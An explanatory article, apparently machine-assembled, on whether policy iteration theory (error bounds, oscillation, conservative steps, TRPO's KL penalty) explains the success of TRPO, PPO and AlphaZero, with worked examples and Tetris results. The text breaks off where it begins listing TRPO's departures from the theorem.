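# Does policy iteration theory explain the success of trust-region methods and AlphaZero?

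## What is policy iteration, and what would count as explaining its success?

Policy iteration is a method for finding the best way to act when each decision affects later ones. It alternates between calculating how well the current way of acting does from every situation and switching, in each situation, to the action that these calculations show is best. The American engineer Ronald Howard set out the method in 1960. It is one of the foundations of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards.

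Two families of reinforcement-learning systems have since succeeded on problems far larger than any Howard could have solved. One changes its behaviour in deliberately small steps. Its best-known algorithms are TRPO and PPO, and descendants of PPO now train language models. The other, best known for AlphaZero, combines tree search with games that the program plays against itself. Researchers usually justify both by appeal to policy iteration, which comes with a proof that it works. But the proof depends on conditions that these systems do not fully meet, so it may explain only part of their success, or none of it. Judging how much it explains requires some agreement on what would count as an explanation.

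### States, policies and values

The theory models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that this restriction excludes nothing in principle, because one can always include the history in the state. Doing so greatly increases the number of states.

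A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies, we reduce a stream of rewards to a single number by adding the rewards up, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ is a number below 1, so only the next 1/(1−γ) steps or so matter, which is about ten steps when γ is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99.

The value function V(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards from state s when the policy chooses every action. Q(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a and the policy chooses every action after it. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better a is than the policy's average action in that state, so an action with a positive advantage is a possible improvement to the policy.

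Values in neighbouring states constrain one another. The value of a state equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state:

V(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ], with a drawn from the policy and s′ from the MDP.

This is the Bellman equation. Each state has one, and they are linear, so for a small MDP we can just solve them.

### The method and its proof

Policy iteration alternates between two steps until the policy no longer changes. The evaluation step solves the Bellman equations for the current policy to get its value function. The improvement step builds a new policy π′ that is greedy with respect to that value function, meaning that it picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) in every state.

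The policy improvement theorem guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state. This is not obvious, because Q(s, a) is calculated as if the old policy makes every decision after the first, and the new policy may also change those later decisions.

Bertsekas (2022), in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, proves it with a sequence of hybrid policies. Let V₁ be the value of following π′ for one step and π from then on. Since π′ picks the best first action, V₁ ≥ V in every state. Let V₂ be the value of following π′ for two steps and then π. After its first step this hybrid has value V₁ where the previous one had V, and V₁ is at least as large, so V₂ ≥ V₁. The same argument applies at every later step:

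V ≤ V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ V₃ ≤ …

After N steps, the old policy affects only rewards weighted by γᴺ or less, and γᴺ approaches zero as N grows. The sequence therefore converges to the value of π′, which must be at least V.

If the greedy step brings no gain in any state, then V(s) already equals the maximum over actions of the reward plus the discounted next value. Only the optimal value function satisfies that equation, so the policy is optimal. Policy iteration must reach this point because a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies (the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states) and it never returns to a policy it has improved on.

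### A toymaker with two states

Howard illustrated the method with a toymaker whose current toy is either a success or a failure. The toymaker can pay for advertising when the toy is a success, or for research when it is a failure. Each costs 2 units now and raises the chance of having a successful toy in the next period. The numbers below come from a set of MIT course solutions.

| Current toy | Action | Reward now | Chance of a successful toy next |
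|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | No advertising | 6 | 0.5 |
| Successful | Advertising | 4 | 0.8 |
| Unsuccessful | No research | −3 | 0.4 |
| Unsuccessful | Research | −5 | 0.7 |

Take γ = 0.9 and start with the policy that never spends. Write S for the value of the successful state and U for the value of the unsuccessful one. The Bellman equations are

S = 6 + 0.9 (0.5 S + 0.5 U)
U = −3 + 0.9 (0.4 S + 0.6 U)

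and their solution is S ≈ 15.5, U ≈ 5.6. That completes the evaluation.

The improvement step uses these values to evaluate the alternative actions. Advertising yields 4 + 0.9 (0.8 × 15.5 + 0.2 × 5.6) ≈ 16.2, compared with 15.5 under the current policy. Research yields −5 + 0.9 (0.7 × 15.5 + 0.3 × 5.6) ≈ 6.3, compared with 5.6. Each has an advantage of about 0.67. The advantages are equal because both actions reduce the immediate reward by 2 and raise the chance of being in the better state next by 0.3. The better state is worth 9.9 more than the worse one, so that extra chance is worth 2.67 after discounting by one step.

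So the greedy policy advertises and does research. A second evaluation gives S ≈ 22.2 and U ≈ 12.3. Dropping the advertising would now yield 21.5 instead of 22.2, and dropping the research would yield 11.6 instead of 12.3. The greedy policy is now the same as the current policy, so the method stops at the optimum after a single change.

Each value rose by 6.7, ten times the advantage of 0.67. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) builds on an identity that explains this factor of ten, from earlier work by Sham Kakade and John Langford. The gain from a new policy equals the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the path the new policy takes. Here the advantage is 0.67 at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1−0.9) = 10. Small advantages add up to a larger gain, provided they are positive in the states the new policy visits.

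The optimal policy also depends on the discount factor. In the MIT solutions, never spending is best when the future counts for almost nothing, and always spending is best as γ approaches 1. With these numbers, the switch comes at γ ≈ 0.69.

### Where approximation enters

Chess has too many positions for anyone to write down a Bellman equation for each one, so a large system has to estimate values from samples. Murphy describes two basic methods. Monte Carlo estimation runs the policy to the end of an episode, adds up the rewards and averages over many runs. The estimates are noisy because each total depends on many chance events. Temporal-difference learning adjusts the estimate for a state towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This is usually more efficient, but it trains partly on its own estimates, and with a neural network it can diverge.

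The network is a second source of error. A table would have a separate entry for each state, but the network uses the same parameters for all of them, so correcting the estimate for one position also changes the estimates for others, including positions the program has never encountered. This makes learning possible in a game like Go, but it also means we can't expect the estimates to be right everywhere.

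Improvement becomes inexact too. The new policy is usually also a network, and gradient descent moves it towards the better actions without making it fully greedy. *Simulation-based search* (Silver and Barreto, 2022) describes this as a projection, in which the algorithm computes an improved policy and then looks for the closest policy that the network can represent.

Errors of this kind can do disproportionate damage. Suppose the toymaker has found the optimal policy, but the next evaluation puts the successful state 1.25 too low and the unsuccessful state 1.25 too high. The estimated gap shrinks from 9.9 to 7.4. An extra 0.3 chance of success now seems to be worth slightly less than 2, so the greedy step cancels both the advertising and the research, and the true values fall by 6.7 in each state. If the same error recurs at the next evaluation, the toymaker keeps the worse policy. Policy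 iteration with such errors is called approximate policy iteration. It needs its own guarantees, which are weaker than the theorem above.

### The two families

The first family began with TRPO (trust region policy optimization). Schulman and colleagues used it to train some neural-network policies to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, and others to play Atari games from screen images. They found that performance tended to improve steadily with little tuning. TRPO estimates advantages under the current policy, shifts probability towards actions with high advantages, and limits how far the policy may move in one update. Its successor, PPO (proximal policy optimization), limits the move by simpler means, and Murphy lists PPO and its relative GRPO among the algorithms for training language models. In terms of Howard's method, estimating advantages is evaluation, and shifting probability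 towards the better actions is a cautious form of greedy improvement. Schulman and colleagues call the idealised algorithm behind TRPO an approximate policy iteration scheme.

The second family comes from the AI company DeepMind. Its Go program AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned without human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 100-game matches in which AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo. In both DeepMind programs, a neural network guides a tree search, the search chooses the moves, and the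 network then learns to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) calls the search a "policy improvement operator", treats self-play with search as policy evaluation, and describes the whole as "a policy iteration procedure".

### What an explanation would have to do

DeepMind (2017) told general readers that each iteration makes AlphaGo Zero a little stronger, and that stronger play produces better games to learn from, which lead to more accurate networks. This is close to the improvement theorem in plain words. It is right as a description, but it does not yet explain why AlphaGo Zero's loop kept improving when the toymaker's loop could get worse after one bad estimate.

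Nor does the label "policy iteration" settle anything. The framework of Silver and Barreto covers AlphaZero, but also the tree search behind the first master-level Go programs and the simple simulations behind a strong Scrabble program. A description that fits programs of such different kinds and strengths cannot by itself account for the strength of one of them. Four tests ask for more:

1. Do the theorem's assumptions hold in the system?
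2. Is its bound informative at realistic numbers?
3. Does it predict which variants work better?
4. Does it predict where the system fails?

Trust-region methods and AlphaZero do not meet the assumptions of Howard's theorem. The theorem requires exact values and an improvement step that makes no state worse, but Schulman and colleagues concede that with estimated values, some states will almost unavoidably have a negative expected advantage. Games add another difficulty because an MDP's rules for what happens next must stay fixed, and an opponent who is also learning changes them. Silver and Barreto present AlphaZero as policy iteration, but they call its improvement step "heuristic" and suggest replacing it with a principled one. The serious candidates for an explanation are therefore the theorems for inexact policy iteration, whose assumptions are weaker but still need checking.

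A theorem can also be true but useless. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can collect more than 100 in total discounted reward. A guarantee that the learned policy falls short of the best by at most 500 is then vacuous, because it holds for every policy, including the worst. TRPO has a milder version of this problem. Schulman and colleagues note that the penalty derived from their theory would make the steps very small, so they use a looser constraint instead.

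A theory is less likely to be right by accident when it predicts how variants of an algorithm will perform. Policy iteration implies that removing the improvement step should weaken play, and it did in AlphaGo Zero. The network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its preferred move without search, against 5,185 for the full program, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. But Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also compared network designs on a fixed set of training games. Changing to a residual network, in which layers add corrections to their input, gained over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one gained about 600 more. These gains can be described in the theory as smaller approximation errors, but nothing in the theory gives a reason to expect them from those two changes.

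A method's failures are the sharpest test of a theory built to justify it, because such a theory can easily accommodate the successes. AlphaGo Zero was slow to master ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, and nothing in the improvement theorem implies that ladders should be especially hard. Earlier literature had also suggested that self-play training would oscillate or forget what it had learned, but AlphaGo Zero's did neither. That result is consistent with worst-case theory, which allows for such trouble without predicting it, but something outside the theory has to explain the smooth progress. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out a limit that does fit the theory: a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. The theorem covers one MDP at a time, so this is expected, though hardly anyone would have needed the theorem to expect it.

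## What does the theory guarantee when evaluation is inexact?

The toymaker's bad estimate cost 6.7 units of value in each state. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave the standard limit on such losses in their 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*. If the estimated value function is never off by more than ε in any state, then approximate policy iteration eventually produces policies that fall short of the optimum, in every state, by at most

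2γε / (1−γ)².

### Where the bound comes from

The first half of the proof limits the damage that a single improvement step can do. Suppose the estimates are within ε of the true values of the current policy π, and let π′ be greedy with respect to those estimates. An action's value depends on the discounted value of the next state, so an error of ε there shifts the action's estimated value by at most γε. At worst the best action looks γε too bad and an inferior one looks γε too good, and the greedy choice gives up 2γε. The new policy can repeat this mistake at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1−γ). So in every state

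V′ ≥ V − 2γε/(1−γ),

where V and V′ are the true values of π and π′. With ε = 0, this is the policy improvement theorem again.

The other half tracks the distance from the optimum. Let L be the current policy's largest shortfall in any state. With exact values, a greedy step would cut it to γL or less, because the new policy makes the best possible first move and any remaining shortfall lies at least one discounted step away. With errors, the new shortfall L′ satisfies

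L′ ≤ γL + 2γε/(1−γ).

Each round multiplies the old shortfall by γ and adds at most 2γε/(1−γ). In the long run, L is therefore at most 2γε/(1−γ)², the level at which these two effects balance. One factor of the horizon 1/(1−γ) arises because a policy can repeat a mistake at every step, and the other because mistakes from successive rounds can accumulate.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 198. No policy's value exceeds 100, so the bound is vacuous, even though ε is only one ten-thousandth of the range of possible values. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 would require an ε of about 0.0005, and nobody could check that a network is that accurate in every position of Go. The bound is much tighter for shorter horizons. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε, it is 1.8 out of a possible 10.

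### Is the bound tight?

*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) describes an example from the 1996 book that reaches the limit, so a better proof could not lower it. The example's states form a chain. In every state except the first, the agent can either move one place down the chain without penalty or stay and incur a penalty, which is larger further up the chain. The best policy always moves, so it never incurs a penalty.

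In round k, the estimate for state k is ε too low and the estimate for state k+1 is ε too high. Staying and moving then look equally good in state k+1, so a greedy policy may stay there and incur a penalty at every step. The mistake shows up in the next evaluation, but new errors lead to another mistake in the next state up, with a slightly larger penalty. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the penalty approaches 1.98 per step, for a discounted total of 198.

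So no smaller bound that depends only on ε and γ can hold for every MDP. The example needs errors that move up the chain in step with the algorithm, which is hardly typical. Bertsekas (2010) says in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming* that experiments usually do better than the bound, though he still finds the bound "far from reassuring" when γ is close to 1.

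He also proves a much sharper bound for when the policies stop changing. A policy that is greedy with respect to its own estimates can gain at most 2γε from any one-step deviation, so its total loss is at most 2γε/(1−γ). In the numerical example this is 1.98 instead of 198. The toymaker who keeps making the same error also settles on one policy, so the sharper bound applies and gives 22.5 instead of 225. Both are well above the true loss of 6.7.

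Scherrer and Lesner showed how to get most of this improvement even if the policies never converge. Their program keeps the last m policies and cycles through them as it acts, newest first. With m = 100, the bound in the example falls to about 3.1. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2013) extended the idea to a broader family of algorithms and showed that the resulting guarantee is tight too. But TRPO and AlphaZero act with their current policy, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

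### From worst-case to average error

Training fits the value function to sampled states, so it controls the average error over the distribution they are drawn from, usually written ν, but not the worst-case error. A network can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in positions that rarely appear in the samples.

Rémi Munos showed in 2003 how to work with average errors instead, and Amir-massoud Farahmand, Munos and Csaba Szepesvári refined the analysis in 2010. The price is an extra factor, the concentrability coefficient C. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) gives a family of such bounds, one of which is

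eventual loss ≤ 2γ√C / (1−γ)² × root-mean-square error under ν.

The coefficient C measures the mismatch between the training states and the states that policies can reach. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) defines it as a weighted average of numbers c(1), c(2) and so on, with less weight on later steps. If an agent starts from the states where good performance matters and follows any sequence of i policies, one step each, its probability of ending in a given state is at most c(i) times that state's share of the training data. The number c(i) is the smallest for which this always holds.

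If training samples all states equally in a deterministic puzzle with a million states, each state has a probability of one in a million. But a policy can be certain to be in one particular state after three moves, so c(3) is a million. A coefficient of that size multiplies the bound by a thousand. If the training data leave out a reachable state, the coefficient is infinite.

So the refinement replaces an error that nobody can measure with one that can be estimated, but it adds a coefficient that depends on every possible policy. It also keeps the factor 1/(1−γ)². Random transitions make the coefficient smaller, because they spread every policy's visits over many states. Go and chess are among the least favourable cases, because each move has only one possible outcome.

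Scherrer tested these ideas on about 800 randomly generated MDPs with 50 to 200 states, using one value-function parameter for every ten states. Standard approximate policy iteration tended to do worst on average and varied most between runs. Its disadvantage against more cautious schemes shrank as transitions became more random, as expected from the coefficients. These results support the theory, but only on problems small enough to solve exactly.

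Scherrer also ranks the versions of the coefficient. The mildest one compares the training data only with the states that an optimal policy visits. It equals 1 if the data come from exactly those states, and *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) points out that a human expert may know roughly which states these are. Conservative policy iteration, which changes the policy only a little at a time, has a guarantee in terms of this version, but standard approximate policy iteration does not.

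### Why policies can go round in circles

The bound is much better when the policies converge, but with approximate policy iteration they may not. Exact policy iteration never returns to a policy it has improved on, whereas the approximate version can do so repeatedly, which researchers call policy oscillation.

Bertsekas explains geometrically why policy iteration can cycle when evaluation is approximate. He divides the space of the approximator's parameters into regions, one for each policy, containing the parameter settings for which that policy is greedy. Evaluating a policy produces a point in this space. The algorithm stops if the point lies in the policy's own region, and otherwise switches to the policy whose region contains it. With exact values, only an optimal policy's point lies in its own region. With approximation, there may be no policy whose point does. The algorithm then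 never stops, and because the number of policies is finite, it must eventually cycle.

His example has only two states. In the first, the program can try to stay or leave for the second. Trying to stay succeeds with probability p and then earns a reward. The program always returns from the second state to the first and earns nothing for it. The approximator has one parameter, r, and values the first state at r and the second at 2r.

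With p = 0.8, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the policy that always leaves earns nothing. Its evaluation gives r = 0, and the greedy step switches to trying to stay, which is the optimal policy. Temporal-difference evaluation of that policy gives r ≈ 2.2, so the estimated values are 2.2 for the first state and 4.4 for the second. The true values are about 6.8 and 6.1. The second state wrongly appears better than the first, so the greedy step goes back to leaving, and the cycle repeats.

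*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that oscillations are common with temporal-difference methods even on very simple problems, and that there is often no way to check how good the policies in the cycle are. The policies do converge under a restricted form of approximation that pools similar states and solves the smaller problem. But convergence doesn't guarantee a good policy. In a small example in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020), approximate policy iteration converges to the worse of two policies.

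In *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration*, Wagner traces the cycles to the length of the step. He considers policies that give each action a score and choose it with a probability that grows exponentially with the score. Moving the scores along the natural gradient, the direction of fastest improvement for a given change in the action probabilities, improves such a policy gradually. Wagner shows that a greedy step is the limit of this update as the step becomes infinitely long.

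An infinitely long step, such as the greedy step, does no harm when the values are exact, because performance keeps rising all the way. But if the values are approximate, the gradient may lead towards a policy that chooses randomly among actions, and such a policy lies at a finite distance. The greedy step then overshoots it, and the next step overshoots it again in the opposite direction.

Suppose a program faces two decisions in a row, cannot tell them apart, and earns a reward only for going left and then right. Tossing a coin at each decision succeeds a quarter of the time, while any deterministic policy fails. If the program mostly goes left and occasionally explores, going right looks better, but once it mostly goes right, going left looks better.

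Wagner's account suggests shorter steps as a remedy. However, Wagner (2013) proved in *Optimistic Policy Iteration and Natural Actor-Critic* that a large class of methods with softened greedy steps can avoid oscillation but, except in one pathological case, can never converge to an optimal policy.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to large neural networks, because the approximators in these examples are too crude to represent the true values. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) doubts that oscillation causes the rapid changes of the greedy policy seen in deep reinforcement learning, since the networks should be able to represent any value function reasonably well. Such capacity would also fit AlphaGo Zero's smooth progress.

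Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that the theory behind TRPO and PPO often fails once a network replaces the table of values. They restore part of the original guarantee by changing the evaluation step so that the estimates never fall from one round to the next and never exceed the true values. The policy's true value then cannot fall below the current estimate, though the policy can still get worse. TRPO and PPO succeeded without this protection.

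### What happened in Tetris

Tetris became the standard test of these methods. The player places falling pieces on a board 10 columns wide and 20 rows high, and completed rows disappear. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible boards, so researchers usually estimated a board's value as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of holes and the height of each column.

*Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*, by Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, reviews the earlier results and adds new ones from 2013. The scores below are average lines per game on the full-size board. λ-policy iteration blends policy iteration with a related method, value iteration. The cross-entropy method, which is not a form of policy iteration, tries many random settings of the weights, plays games with each, keeps the best and samples new settings around them.

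| Method | Features | Lines per game |
|---|---|---|
| λ-policy iteration | 22 older features | 4,000 |
| Natural policy gradient | 22 older features | 6,800 |
| Cross-entropy | 22 older features | 350,000 |
| λ-policy iteration | 9 newer features | 2,500 |
| Classification, no value function | 9 newer features | 12,000,000 |
| Classification with a value function | 9 newer features | 21,000,000 |
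| Cross-entropy | 9 newer features | 20,000,000 |

Tetris scores vary greatly with details of the game. In *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross-Entropy*, Thiery and Scherrer report a controller that clears about 35 million lines in the simplified version common in research and about 910,000 in the original game. But a gap of several thousandfold is too large for such details to explain.

The random search had found much better weights for the same 22 features than policy iteration had. Bertsekas suspected that policy iteration was oscillating between poor policies. Wagner looked for these oscillations and found that they were mostly temporary. He also found that the matrices in the calculation became so close to singular that small errors could be hugely magnified, and he considers this numerical instability the more likely cause of the poor results.

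Gabillon and colleagues started instead from the idea that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than their value functions. Their program samples boards and scores each possible placement of the piece by simulating a few further moves under the current policy, then adding the rewards collected to an estimated value for the final board. It then trains a classifier to choose good placements, penalising each wrong choice by how far its score falls below the best one, and uses the classifier as the new policy. A simpler version has no value function and scores placements by the rewards alone, but it still reached 12 million lines.

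This makes sense because a policy only needs to rank actions correctly. Adding 1,000 to the estimated value of every board would be a huge error in the classical bound but would not change any move. Bertsekas (2010) had already warned in *Approximate Policy Iteration* that more accurate values need not produce better policies. The newer theory in *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (2012) covers errors in both the greedy step and the values, so it does apply to classification.

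The comparison has weaknesses, though. On the large board, λ-policy iteration used 620,000 simulated moves per round, while the classification methods used 16 million. The results also depended on the features. On a smaller board with the newer features, classification with a value function cleared 4,300 lines and λ-policy iteration cleared 400. With the older features, λ-policy iteration cleared 350, and classification needed ten times its original budget to match the cross-entropy method's 500. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference complained that the paper gave too little insight into why classification did better.

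Gabillon and colleagues took their training boards from games by an excellent existing controller, which rarely lets the stack grow high. Because the bounds depend on the training distribution, they expected better results from including boards of many different heights, and results did improve significantly. But they also set γ to 1, which makes every bound with 1−γ in the denominator infinite. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019) still called a player from this line of work the most successful so far, so these bounds guarantee nothing in the setting of the method's best-known success.

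### How many steps does exact policy iteration need?

The guarantee is loose even when evaluation is exact. Each round leaves a shortfall of at most γ times its previous value, so for γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 100 is guaranteed to fall to 1 within 459 rounds. In practice, exact policy iteration is usually much faster, and in the toymaker example it needed only one change of policy.

*The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (Christ and Yannakakis, 2022) reviews the proven bounds on how many rounds policy iteration needs. Yinyu Ye showed in 2011 that, for a fixed discount factor, this number grows at most polynomially with the size of the MDP, however large the rewards. The result rules out exponential growth in that case, but it does not explain why a handful of rounds is often enough, and a polynomial in the number of Tetris boards would still be enormous.

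Without discounting, policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds. John Fearnley constructed MDPs that show this in 2010, and others extended the result to discount factors extremely close to 1. Christ and Yannakakis use a construction that works like a binary counter. Some states act as digits, each with an action for 0 and an action for 1, and setting a digit to 1 earns more than all the lower digits together. Whenever a higher digit switches to 1, the lower ones reset to 0. Every round improves the policy, but with 30 digits the algorithm passes through more than a billion policies before it reaches all ones. These examples do not explain why people rarely encounter such slow runs.

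Small changes to the rewards and probabilities do not always make policy iteration fast. Christ and Yannakakis built MDPs with N states on which it needs at least 2^(cN^(1/3)) rounds, for some constant c > 0, even after arbitrary changes of up to 1/N to the rewards and probabilities. Fearnley's earlier construction had left this possibility open, because it used exponentially large rewards and exponentially small probabilities, which a little noise might spoil. The result means that policy iteration's speed can't be explained the way Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the speed of the simplex algorithm for linear programming, by showing that small random changes to a problem make it easy on average.

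The changes never add transitions, because the set of possible transitions in a real problem is usually meaningful. The result leaves open whether larger changes would make the problem easy. Since small changes do not, the speed of policy iteration in practice probably depends on how states are connected in real problems. Neither Ye's theorem nor the hard examples show which connections make it fast.

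## Why should small policy changes be safer?

A greedy step can change the policy in every state at once, even if the estimated advantages are tiny. This is how estimates that were off by 1.25 led the toymaker to cancel all spending. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proposed going only part of the way to the greedy policy, and proved that a short enough step improves the policy even if the greedy policy is wrong in some states. TRPO's guarantee extends this one, and both start from the identity that explained the toymaker's factor of ten.

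### The performance difference lemma

Let π be the old policy, with value function V and advantage A, and let π′ be any new policy. The advantage of an action is the expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Now follow π′ from a state s₀ and add up these quantities, discounting as usual:

[r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γV(s₃) − V(s₂)] + …

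The term γV(s₁) from the first bracket cancels with −γV(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line. Only the rewards and −V(s₀) remain. The expected discounted sum of the rewards is V′(s₀), the value of the new policy, so

V′(s₀) − V(s₀) = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + … ], with states and actions from π′.

This equation, the performance difference lemma, holds exactly, however different the two policies are. But the states on the right-hand side are those that the new policy visits, and the new policy has not run yet. A program would have to run each candidate policy to compare them using this equation.

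The surrogate objective avoids this by using the states that the old policy visited. It starts from the old policy's value and adds the discounted advantages that the new policy's actions would have in those states. A program can estimate the surrogate for any candidate policy from data it already has. Schulman and colleagues note that the surrogate and the true performance have the same value and the same slope at the old policy. A small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves true performance, but the slope doesn't determine how small the step must be.

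For the toymaker, the surrogate is right however much the policy changes, because spending has the same advantage in both states and it doesn't matter how often each one occurs. Usually, those frequencies matter. Suppose a cook who never salts the soup has two chances to do so. Salting once raises the soup's score by 1 point, but salting twice leaves it 10 points below the unsalted soup. The cook then changes policy and salts with probability α at each chance, whether or not the soup already contains salt.

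The soup is always unsalted under the old policy, and salting unsalted soup has an advantage of 1, so the surrogate predicts a gain of 2α. Under the new policy, however, a fraction α of the soups are already salted at the second chance. Salting those again has an advantage of −11, because it turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 10. Applied to the states the new policy reaches, the lemma gives a gain of α + (1−α)α − 11α², or 2α − 12α².

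| Probability of salting (α) | Gain according to the surrogate | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | −10 |

The error of 12α² comes entirely from soups in which the cook departs from the old policy twice. Halving α halves the predicted gain but quarters the error, so a small enough α always brings a real gain. A cook who knew the value of salted soup would not salt it again, but following the old policy produced no data about salted soup.

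### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's algorithm mixes the old policy with a greedy or nearly greedy one, π⁺:

π_new = (1−α) π + α π⁺

At each step, the new policy follows π⁺ with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Let Ā be the average advantage of π⁺ over the states the old policy visits. If Ā is positive, a small enough α guarantees an improvement, even if π⁺ chooses bad actions in some states.

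The proof follows the soup example. The probability that the new policy has not yet used π⁺ after t steps is (1−α)ᵗ. As long as it has not, it visits states exactly as often as the old policy would, and the surrogate is right. Errors can arise only when it uses π⁺ after having used it before. Adding up the worst possible errors gives

gain ≥ α/(1−γ) × [ Ā − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1−α)) ],

where ε is the largest expected advantage of π⁺ in any state, ignoring its sign.

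If rewards lie between 0 and R, setting α = (1−γ)²Ā/4R guarantees a gain of at least (1−γ)Ā²/8R. (Kakade and Langford's formulas look slightly different because they multiply all values by 1−γ.) With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and Ā = 1, the mixing weight is 0.000025, so the new policy follows π⁺ in one step out of 40,000. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125, while values can be as high as 100.

Such tiny steps let the algorithm tolerate less accurate values. Its guarantee depends on the average error over visited states, whereas the classical guarantee depends on the error in the worst state. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) makes a similar point about a related method, which needs value estimates only at states the agent visits. Simulations from those states can supply the estimates.

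As a safety check, the algorithm also estimates Ā from fresh simulations before each update and stops if the result is too small. This check would have stopped the toymaker from cancelling the spending, which has a true average advantage of −0.67. Without it, a small step would still have been in the wrong direction, but it would have done less damage. A mixture with α = 0.1 would have lost 0.67 instead of 6.7.

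Kakade and Langford also bound the number of updates. If the tolerance for error is 1% of the largest possible value, the algorithm stops after at most 720,000 updates, however many states there are. But the final policy may still be poor. They describe a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, every action looks equally useless. They therefore assume that the algorithm can start from a wide range of states, including ones that its current policy would rarely reach.

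### TRPO's bound

Mixtures are awkward in practice because each update adds another policy to the mixture. Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any new policy by replacing α with the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state. In a given state, this distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. It is also the probability that the two policies choose different actions when they run on the same random numbers, arranged so that they agree as often as possible. The argument about repeated departures from the old policy therefore still applies.

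The square of the total variation distance is never larger than the KL divergence, which leads to the bound behind TRPO:

performance of π′ ≥ surrogate − 4εγ/(1−γ)² × (largest KL divergence in any state).

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. If π′ is the old policy, the KL divergence is zero and the right-hand side equals the old performance. So any policy that raises the right-hand side also raises the true performance. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side in every round therefore never lowers performance, provided that the advantages are exact. Schulman and colleagues remark that the result resembles mirror descent, which has its own convergence theory.

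### How small is small enough?

Take γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. The penalty coefficient is then 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600.

The surrogate gain has a limit too. In each state, the expected advantage of the new policy is at most twice the total variation distance, and the discounted number of steps is 100. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Writing D for the largest KL divergence, the surrogate gain is therefore at most about 141√D. The bound can guarantee an improvement only if

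141√D > 39,600 D,

which requires D to be below about 0.000013. TRPO's usual limit is 0.01, which is some 800 times larger.

In a state with two equally likely actions, a KL divergence of 0.000013 allows the probability of the better action to rise from 50% to about 50.25%, while TRPO's limit allows it to rise to about 57%. This comparison understates the gap, because TRPO limits the average divergence over states, while the theorem limits the divergence in the state where the policy changes most.

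Changing ε would not help, because ε multiplies both the gain and the penalty. The threshold depends only on the discount factor γ and equals (1−γ)²/(8γ²), which is about 0.0015 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.0000001 for γ = 0.999. A step of 0.01 could have a guarantee only if γ were below about 0.78, where fewer than five steps ahead matter. Language models are at the other extreme, since their answers may run to thousands of steps.

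Part of the gap exists because the proof is looser than it needs to be. Schulman and colleagues use a relation between total variation and KL divergence that is weaker than Pinsker's inequality by a factor of two. Their last step also replaces 1 − γ(1−α) in a denominator with the smaller number 1 − γ. Undoing both simplifications raises the threshold to about 0.0002, still only a fiftieth of TRPO's limit. Kakade and Langford report that their bound is exact for every α in a two-state example, so a better proof could not close the rest of the gap for every task.

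### From the theorem to the program

TRPO departs from the theorem in five ways:

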